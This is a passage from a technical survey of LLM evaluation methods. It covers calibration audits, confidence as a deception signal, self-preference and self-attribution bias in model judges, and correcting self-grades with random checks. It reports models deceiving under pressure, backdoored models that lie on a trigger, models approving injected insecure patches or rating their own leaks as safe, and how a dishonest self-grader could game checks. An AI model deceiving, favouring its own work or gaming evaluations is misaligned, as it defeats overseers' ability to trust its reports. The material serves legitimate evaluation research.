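A *calibration audit* compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on a labelled reference set. In the version by Rabanser and colleagues, the model fails if the gap in any confidence band exceeds a limit the auditor sets. A cryptographic proof shows that the confidence scores come from the audited model, without revealing its weights. The proof took 0.42 seconds per item for the loan network but 333 seconds per item for a network that estimates age from photographs, so it would probably be impractical for large language models. Failing the audit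 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering, because models that nobody has tampered with are often miscalibrated too.

Some of the distortions in their experiments may have been unusually easy to detect. In one set of photographs, the target region contained 1% of the images, but the ECE rose from 6.6 to 18.2 points. Changing the confidence of 1% of the images can move the ECE by at most 2 points, so the alteration must have affected images outside the region. A distortion confined to the region would change the ECE much less.

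An audit also covers only the regions that its reference data cover. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the target region from the reference set, the distortion became harder to detect. In the 10,000-item pool, a reference set drawn only from the other 9,800 items would show almost perfect calibration. If the evaluators labelled just three of the 200 items and looked at them separately, they would find three mistakes at 99% confidence, which would have a one-in-a-million chance of happening if the confidence were accurate.

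A model that is well calibrated on familiar material may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that improves calibration. In one test, which averaged the stated confidence of the attempts that agreed, training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data. On other questions, the ECE fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still higher than the 17.6 points measured on the familiar questions before training.

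Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, describe a related problem with *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. A probe trained only on easy questions gives uninformative estimates on hard ones. Language also affects calibration. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on English questions. On the same benchmark in African languages, the expected calibration error was 56 points for stated confidence and 43 for token probability.

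The evaluated model's output should therefore not influence what goes into the reference set. Even an honest model that lists the topics it finds difficult would leave out the ones where it is confidently wrong. Evaluators can draw part of the set at random and choose the rest by features that do not depend on the model's output, such as subject, language or date. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that an auditor who supplies the data gets a stronger test because the model's owner cannot make it easier, but the auditor has to pay to collect material the owner has not seen.

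### Low confidence as a sign of deception

Confidence can also reveal a problem that isn't visible in the answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be true (*belief*) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (*commitment*). Deceptive answers tended to have low belief but higher commitment.

The main tests used Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash on two benchmarks, DeceptionBench and MASK, whose prompts put models under pressure to mislead without asking for false answers. A separate model, GPT-5 Nano, compared the reasoning and answers with the known facts and labelled each response as deceptive or not. The detection scores are *AUROC* values, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer has a lower belief rating than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance,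 and 1 is perfect.

| Model | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.884 | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.716 | 0.825 |

Commitment was a weaker signal, with scores of 0.732 and 0.723 for Qwen. Scores for belief reached 0.99 when Asad and colleagues added answers from prompts that explicitly asked for falsehoods, but differences between the prompts may explain part of that.

Prompting barely shifted the belief ratings. Instructions to give a false answer with as much certainty as possible raised commitment but changed average belief by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in deceptive answers also stayed low when the same model rated them in a new conversation, without the original instructions.

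This is consistent with the evidence of overconfidence. A model that misleads someone may still rate its answer as false when asked directly, while an honestly mistaken model rates its answer as true. Low belief can therefore help find deception, but not the confident mistakes in the 10,000-item pool.

Training can remove the signal. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to give false answers when a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For one of them, every confidence measure had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

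Deception was also common in these tests, making up 47% to 57% of responses on DeceptionBench and 19% to 28% on MASK, depending on the prompt and model. Suppose instead that 1% of answers are deceptive, and that belief ratings for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.884. A threshold that flags 10% of honest answers would catch about 66% of the deceptive ones, but only about one in 16 flagged answers would be deceptive. That is still about six times the rate in a random sample, so low belief ratings could help reviewers choose which answers to read closely.

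## How fairly does a model grade its own work?

Researchers call a language model that grades answers a *judge*. When Claude Opus 5 judged eight models' answers to 620 questions from practising doctors, it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones. The seven other judges also gave its answers the best average rank, so its high ranking of itself alone doesn't show favouritism. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but that was still higher than the other judges placed them.

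Both results, from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, show why the rate at which a judge prefers its own work is a poor measure of bias. A strong model should often prefer its own answers because they are often better. On tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, and that much of this preference was justified. To measure bias, researchers need a separate estimate of the answers' quality.

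### Separating bias from quality

One approach is to ask other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a judge choose between its own answer and a rival's on 500 prompts. The majority choice of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 served as the *gold judgment*. The *DBG score* is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers, minus the win rate they get from the gold judgment:

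$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here δ is the quality gap between the two answers, *b* is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the total into a probability of winning.

In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judgment gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself. Using Llama as the comparison judge would suggest the opposite, because Llama gave Qwen a win rate of only 50.0%. On a sample of 100 answer pairs, the gold judgment agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

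The DBG score depends on more than the bias. If *b* is 0.5, the win rate rises from 50% to 62% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when the judge's own answer is much better. Poor judging also raises the score. Suppose a small model picks at random between its own answers and much better ones. Its own answers win 50% of the time, and if they win only 8% under the gold judgment, the DBG score is 42 points even though the model has no preference for its own answers.

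Something like this probably happened with the smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a DBG score of 41.7 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* reanalysed their published data using its control, which replaces the judge's own inferior answer with another model's. The 0.5B model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time on average, and it chose other models' inferior answers just as often. Qwen2.5-32B chose its own inferior answers only 22.3% of the time, but that was 11.9 points more often than it chose those of other models. Chen and colleagues had concluded that larger models are less biased, but on this evidence the larger model favoured its own answers and the smaller one did not, even though the larger model was the better judge.

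Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models wrote 5,364 answers, three trained annotators scored each one on several criteria, and the nine models then scored all of the answers too. A regression splits the score from judge *j* into parts:

$$\tilde S = c_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error}$$

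*S* is the human score, *c_j* is the judge's general leniency and β*_j* is how closely its scores follow the human scores. The bonus γ*_j* applies only to the judge's own answers, and λ*_j* only to answers from other models in its family, such as one Claude model grading another. The full model also adjusts for each criterion. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a judge with no general leniency gives 0.65 to its own answer with a human score of 0.5, and 0.40 to an equally good answer from a model outside its family.

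The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was no larger. Noise in the human scores can distort these estimates. If *S* captures only part of an answer's quality, the regression may attribute the rest to γ, making a good model look biased. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

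*The Judge Is Not Impartial* keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge, so it needs no reference score. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered all of the medical questions. Each model then ranked the eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The bias on an answer is

$$D = \text{average rank from the seven outside judges} - \text{rank from its own author}$$

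First place is rank 1, so a positive value means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. The difference averaged 1.22 places. The table shows five of the eight models. The average places are calculated from the published win rates and biases. The score bias compares marks out of 5 for the same answers.

| Judge | Own answer beats competitors | Average place, own judge | Average place, outside judges | Rank bias | Score bias |
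|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Opus 5's rank bias was close to the largest possible. The outside judges ranked its answers 2.0 on average, so if it had always ranked itself first, its bias would have been about 1.0. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the outside judges did but ranked them two places higher. This can happen when a judge marks every answer strictly, and anyone who looked only at its marks would conclude that it was hard on itself.

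The average of 1.22 places slightly overstates the bias. A judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes other answers down, which makes the outside judges look harsher than they would without self-preference. If every judge lifted its own answer by 1.07 places, the measured average would be 1.22. The outside judges could also be wrong about some answers that the author ranked correctly, and the physicians' review that would test this is not finished.

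The bias appeared even though the authors' names were hidden in all of these rankings. Showing the names on 200 of the questions lowered the average bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference, with an average of 1.26 places on 100 questions. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

### Judges from the same family

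A judge can also favour text from other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers from those families. No judge rated its own text. The models made 9,312 judgments across 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

To measure how much judges favor their own family, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The lift was 7.6 points for both, and it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. They chose this comparison because the more obvious measure, a judge's support for its own family compared with its support for the other three,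 mostly tracked how good each family's answers were (a correlation of 0.95). That measure gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi essentially none (−0.4), because Yi's weaker answers hid its judge's preference for them.

The order of the answers mattered even more in this experiment. The judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which cancels a simple preference for the first answer but also discards any real family preference in those pairs.

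### Why a judge might favour its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own news summaries from those written by humans and two other models. Training on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Panickssery and colleagues noted that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference.

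The self-preference they measured without extra training has not held up well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the summary comparisons with its control and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points *less* likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models. These reruns tested the models without extra training, so they do not contradict the result of the training experiment.

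*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether models favour their own answers because they recognise them. Five models answered questions about long passages and then judged pairs of answers. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges that recognised their own answer were more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms lowered both recognition and self-preference. Human raters found the edited answers as good as the originals.

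Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the competing answer in the judge's own style. They expected this to reduce the bias further, but the bias grew, and so did the judges' ability to recognize their own answers. With no difference in style left, each judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong answer if it had got the question wrong. Rewording can't remove this part of the bias, because it comes from the content of the answer.

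Familiarity may bias a judge even when it does not recognise whose text it is grading. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family as to text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's bias, as measured by its DBG score, from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that style explains much of the bias, but not all of it.

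An experiment without written answers adds to the evidence that style plays a role. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models' choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The models then graded all the sets blind. After adjustments for set quality and judge strictness, they favoured their own sets by only 0.003 points on a 7-point scale. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost every set similar marks; including them raises it to 0.18 points. Familiar choices alone therefore seem to have little effect. The task also has no right answer, so mistaken beliefs about facts could not have led a judge to favour its own sets.

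Shared training data can make two models write alike. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, and their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' chat versions of the two models, which had learned from different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Similar writing may reduce a judge's preference for its own answers, but it could also lead the judge to favour another developer's model that learned from much the same text. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that overlapping training data may preserve the bias even when the judge comes from a different model family.

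### Grading an action from the same conversation

A model can also grade the same piece of work differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared three arrangements:

- **Fresh context:** the work appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
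- **Previous turn:** the work appears in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

In one test, the models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. Automated tests showed which patches worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn arrangement. This means that in a random pair of one working and one failing patch, the failing one would get the higher rating 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively. Ratings rose the most for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

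In another test, comments planted in the code told the models to write insecure patches. Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which a model had followed these instructions, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite pattern, in which the model's own action was rated riskier, was five to ten times less common.

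Telling the judge who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point on a 10-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge itself, another model or nobody as the author. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's patch earlier in the conversation as if the judge had written it, the bias mostly disappeared in the coding tests, and the AUROC returned to 0.99. In the computer-use scenarios, some bias remained even though the judge had not produced the actions.

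A developer could easily miss this bias, because a reviewing model tested on a fixed set of patches from other sources will score close to 0.99 but do worse when it reviews its own patches. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues note that the failure resembles collusion, in which a model covers for its own copies, although the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. Their tests were short, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

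### Labels that name the author

Chae and colleagues found that labels affect the scores a model gives. In their second experiment, each judge graded sets of story elements that it had rated about equally without labels. The prompt described each set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale compared with labelling it as another model's, regardless of who had chosen it. All ten judges showed this difference, and six of them both raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

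This conflicts less with the result of Khullar and colleagues than it seems to. On a scale from 0 to 10, the shift of 0.43 would be about 0.7, only slightly more than the half point that Khullar and colleagues regard as small. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. An effect of that size could be present in the coding tests too. Story ideas are also more a matter of opinion than insecure code, which may explain why the label had its largest effect on them. Chae and colleagues did not test the judge's own earlier turns, where Khullar and colleagues found the large shifts.

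The wording of the label may also matter. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, but a model's name does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. That could be one reason showing the names in the medical study did not increase the bias.

Anthropic often uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, so favouritism could hide faults in a new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test for this bias. The judge models read transcripts of agents at work and scored each one for safety from 0 to 10. Some transcripts contained unacceptable actions, such as an agent giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model, but a model outside the test had produced all of them.

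Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured the transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt reminded them that they were Claude. This fits the idea that a name matters more when the judge connects it with itself. Because no judge saw its own work, the test cannot show whether Opus 4.6 is lenient towards transcripts it recognises without a label. In the medical rankings, Opus 5 favoured its own answers without seeing any names, which suggests that this leniency could be the bigger problem.

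### Matching the remedy to the bias

Self-attribution bias is the simplest to remedy, because evaluators can copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. This takes somewhat more computation, since the model cannot reuse what it computed for the earlier conversation. Teams that still prefer a follow-up question should test the reviewer on work it has just produced. Leaving out statements about who wrote the work avoids the label effect and takes no extra computation. But neither remedy removes self-preference, which was present in the medical study even though the judges saw only unlabelled answers.

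Using a judge from a different family than every model being compared removes the most direct form of self-preference. A GPT judge meets this condition when it compares two Claude models, but not when it compares a Claude model with a GPT model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family only for judging.

A panel of judges reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average place of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without each model's rankings of its own answers, Sonnet 5 moves ahead, at about 4.5 to Sol's 4.7. One vote in eight was enough to reverse their order. Evaluators can easily exclude such votes, and they can also balance the model families on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel members changed 18.5% of the pairwise results, compared with a panel that represented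 the families equally.

Panels do not help with biases that all the judges share. In the medical study, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, more than the average self-preference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on the same texts. The model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the humans' ratings. The model judges' ratings of a model's behavior also matched that model's self-description in a way that human ratings did not. Agreement between a judge and a self-description can therefore look like independent confirmation when it partly reflects a shared bias.

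Human scores give evaluators a reference outside the models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend using them to estimate each judge's bias, then subtracting that bias from the judge's later grades. This works if the new answers resemble those used for the estimate. A small checked sample can serve the same purpose.

Reference answers are most useful on questions that the judge cannot answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that harmful self-preference persisted particularly on items the judge had got wrong. On such items, a judge without a reference answer relies on the same mistaken belief that produced its own answer, which neither a fresh context nor a change of style corrects. The paper also reported that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied an experimental control and found this remedy unreliable,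 because several Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning step by step.

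## Can a model's self-grades replace an answer key?

Labels, such as reference answers and human scores, cost money, so some evaluators instead infer a model's accuracy from its own confidence or grades. Without labels, this works only under assumptions about the new data that the evaluators cannot check. They can correct the self-grades, even dishonest ones, by labeling a few hundred randomly chosen answers, but the self-grades then save fewer labels than one might hope.

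### Accuracy from confidence alone

The simplest method estimates the model's accuracy as its average confidence. If the model is overconfident by ten points on average, the estimate is ten points too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed an alternative, *average thresholded confidence* or ATC, which also uses older data with labels:

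1. The model answers the older questions, say 1,000 of them, and makes 150 mistakes.
2. The evaluators find the confidence level that has exactly 150 of those answers below it, say 72%.
3. They count how many answers to the new, unlabelled questions fall below 72%. If 22% do, the predicted error rate is 22%.

For ATC, the number of answers below the confidence threshold has to match the number of wrong answers, but they need not be the same answers. Overconfidence does no harm if it is the same on the labeled set and the new set, because it raises the threshold too. But if the model gave every new answer a confidence of 99% and the threshold was lower, ATC would predict no mistakes.

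On new photographs of familiar kinds of object, ATC's estimate of an image classifier's accuracy was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 points for average confidence. Both methods did much worse when the pictures showed varieties of each class that were absent from the training data. On one such set, ATC was off by 18 points and average confidence by 30.

No method can always estimate a model's accuracy correctly from only the questions, the model's answers and its confidence in them. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about tax law, 8,000 of them with 95% confidence and 2,000 with 60%, for an average of 88%. If the law hasn't changed since the model's training data was collected, the model might be right on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, for an accuracy of 88%. If parliament has since changed some of the rules, the same answers might be right only 80% and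 50% of the time, for an accuracy of 74%. Because the questions, answers and confidences are identical in both cases, any method that uses only these gives the same estimate for both, which must be at least 7 percentage points off in one of them.

Garg and colleagues prove that, even with complete knowledge of the old data and unlimited unlabelled new data, evaluators can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions settle how the correct labels depend on the new inputs. Two common assumptions can give different answers for the same data. *Covariate shift* assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input has a given label does not. *Label shift* assumes that the mix of labels changes but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same.

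Suppose a spam filter flags every email containing the word "offer". Half of the old emails were spam, and the word appeared in 90% of the spam and 30% of the other mail, so the filter was correct 80% of the time. In a new batch, 84% of emails contain the word. Under covariate shift, 75% of flagged emails are still spam and 87.5% of the others are still legitimate, so the filter is correct 77% of the time. Under label shift, the word still appears in 90% of spam and 30% of other mail, so spam must have risen to 90% of the mail, and the filter is correct 88% of the time. The unlabelled emails fit both explanations, so we can't tell from them which accuracy is right.

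### What work on language models adds

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested how well token probabilities predict a language model's accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. They summarised the model's uncertainty at each token of an answer, trained a small classifier on labelled answers from a few benchmarks, and averaged its predictions over other benchmarks. They tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of science and mathematics questions.

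The classifier's error depended heavily on the choice of labelled benchmarks. With one very easy and one very hard set, the average error ranged from 3 points for Phi-3.5-Mini to 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. With two sets of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points. Across all the choices of labelled benchmarks, the best version of ATC had a typical error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. The estimates for whole benchmarks could be accurate even when the classifier was barely better than chance on single answers, because random errors cancel in an average. A team could therefore use this method to find a model's weak subjects, but not to decide which answers to trust.

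Agreement between repeated answers has the same weakness as confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence without labels by predicting how strongly a model favours its answer across repeated attempts. This estimate tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but it is not a probability of being right. In Ding's data on competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both averaged 46% agreement, but their most common answers were right 17% and 24% of the time, respectively.

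Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps on some kinds of questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the model's confidence after this training tracked its accuracy almost exactly on mathematics datasets. On other material, its confidence was far too high for many questions it reliably got wrong, perhaps because it had learned to predict how consistent its answers were.

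### When a second model fills in the labels

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, replaced the missing labels with a surrogate's predictions. The estimate of the average loss is

$$\hat R_{\text{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where π is the surrogate's probability for label *y* and *f(xᵢ)* is the evaluated model's answer. If the evaluated model acts as its own surrogate and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, this is simply one minus its average confidence. Kossen and colleagues therefore train a separate surrogate whose errors differ from the evaluated model's. They buy labels for the items where the surrogate's uncertainty matters most to the estimated loss, and retrain it on them.

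In tests on three sets of images, with surrogates trained on 40,000 pictures, this estimate was much more accurate than weighted sampling with up to 50 labels. It used none of those labels, because retraining on so few made no difference. But the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. In another experiment, the test data included handwritten sevens, while the training data for both the evaluated network and the initial surrogate had none. The estimate was then poor at any labeling budget without retraining, but it beat both weighted and random sampling when the surrogate was retrained regularly.

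The labels affect the estimate only through the surrogate, so the formula doesn't correct the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate predicts a 2% error rate on 8,000 of 10,000 answers and the true rate is 10%, the overall error estimate is 6.4 percentage points too low, and a larger pool would not fix this.

A judge's mistakes can reverse a ranking of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions when every evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy supplies the answer key. A model that gives exactly the judge's answers is also 80% accurate, but it scores 100%. A model that also correctly answers half of the questions the judge gets wrong is 90% accurate and scores 90%. A perfect model scores 80%, because each correct answer is marked wrong where the judge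 made a mistake.

### Correcting self-grades with a random sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, and a large set of model judgments gives a biased one. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. If *gᵢ* is the model's grade for its own answer *i* (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *sᵢ* is the trusted grade, the estimated accuracy is

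$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}\,(s_j-g_j)$$

where *S* is a random sample of *n* answers that the evaluators check. The first term is the average self-grade over all the answers. The second estimates how far that average is from the truth.

Suppose a model grades its own 10,000 answers and passes 92% of them. The evaluators check 400 at random and find that the model wrongly passed 36 (9%) and wrongly failed 8 (2%). In this sample, the model's pass rate was too high by 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points, so the estimated accuracy on all 10,000 answers is 92% − 7% = 85%.

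The first term covers the whole pool and has no sampling error, so the uncertainty comes from the differences. These are −1 for 9% of the answers, +1 for 2% and zero for the rest, so their variance is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points. With the 400 labels alone, the standard error would be 1.8 points, since the variance of a result that is right 85% of the time is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.

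The correction works even if the model grades itself dishonestly. In expectation, the second term equals the true accuracy minus the average self-grade, so adding it to the first term cancels the self-grades. If the model knowingly passed all 1,500 of its wrong answers, the first term would be 100%, about 15% of the checked answers would turn out to be wrongly passed, and the estimate would again be about 85%.

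The correction depends on how the sample is chosen and when the model gives its grades. If the model could choose 400 answers that it had graded correctly, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 92%. The result would be worse if the model could identify which answers the evaluators will check, grade those accurately, and mark all the others correct. The average self-grade would then be 99.4%, the check would find no differences, and the calculated standard error would be zero. To prevent this, evaluators can store all the self-grades before they draw the sample, and draw it without the model's involvement.

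As in active testing, a properly drawn sample can still miss rare errors and give a standard error of zero. This happens in about 13% of samples of 400 if the model wrongly passes 0.5% of its answers and makes no other grading mistakes.

### How many labels do self-grades save?

In the example, the 10,000 self-grades reduce the uncertainty by as much as 85 more random labels would. Evaluators can save somewhat more by giving the self-grades a weight λ:

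$$\hat A_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}\,(s_j-\lambda g_j)$$

The estimate uses only the labels when λ = 0 and is the formula above when λ = 1. The variance is lowest when λ is the covariance of the two grades divided by the variance of the self-grades, which is about 0.65 in the example. *PPI++* (2023) estimates λ from the data, and its results suggest that this is essentially never worse than setting λ to 0 or 1. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that if λ is far too large or has the wrong sign, the estimate is less precise than it would be without self-grades.

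The table shows the results of using 400 checks with four kinds of self-grading when the true accuracy is 85%. The corrected estimate centres on 85% in every row.

| Self-grading | Answers passed | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Random labels needed to match best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% wrongly passed, 1% wrongly failed | 86% | 0.86 points | 0.85 points | 1,770 |
| 9% wrongly passed, 2% wrongly failed | 92% | 1.62 points | 1.55 points | 530 |
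| Passes everything | 100% | 1.79 points | 1.79 points | 400 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 3.07 points | 1.79 points | 400 |

Random grades do not reduce the standard error, and giving them full weight increases it substantially. Grades that are reliably false would be as useful as true ones. If the model failed every right answer and passed every wrong one, the best weight would be −1 and the standard error would be zero. With a well-chosen weight, the worst a model can do by grading dishonestly is make its grades useless for reducing the standard error.

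When combined with a model's self-grades, *n* randomly sampled trusted grades can replace at most *n*/(1 − ρ²) trusted grades used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the self-grades and the trusted grades. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limit holds for pass-or-fail grades and any unbiased method that doesn't model how the grades depend on the individual questions. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when the self-grades are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, self-grades can at most halve the number of trusted grades needed.

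Self-grades can easily meet that condition even when most of them are correct. A model with 85% accuracy that passes all of its answers grades 85% of them correctly, so its self-grades must be more accurate than that before they can escape the limit. The self-grades in the main example are more accurate than a blanket pass, at 89% correct, but they raise the value of the labels by only a third. High agreement with the trusted grades is therefore not evidence of a large saving.

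Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlation with outside judges from 2024. On MMLU and a set of chatbot comparisons, the best possible saving was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability that an answer was right, instead of a pass or fail grade, consistently helped. Judges have become stronger since then, but so have the models to evaluate, and the limit depends on the difference between them. Larger savings remain possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

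### Checking the doubtful grades more often

Zrnic and Candès extend the method to samples that favour uncertain items. In their *active statistical inference*, each answer has its own probability *rᵢ* of a check, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{r_i}\,(s_i-g_i)\right)$$

where ξᵢ is 1 if the evaluators check answer *i* and 0 otherwise. If every *rᵢ* is the same, this is prediction-powered inference. The square-root rule from active testing applies here too, so the best *rᵢ* is proportional to the root of the probability that the self-grade is wrong.

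In the example, the model grades 1,100 of its answers wrongly. Suppose it marks 2,000 of its grades as doubtful, and 800 of these are wrong, as are 300 of the other 8,000. With a budget of 400 checks, the best probability of checking a grade is then about 9.0% if it is marked doubtful and 2.8% if it is not, which gives about 180 checks of doubtful grades and 220 of the others. In the correction, each wrong grade found counts for about 11 answers if it was marked doubtful and about 36 if it was not. The standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.4 points.

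The guarantee has several conditions:

- Every answer needs a positive chance of a check, and the evaluators have to record that chance. Near-zero chances bring back the rare items with enormous weights.
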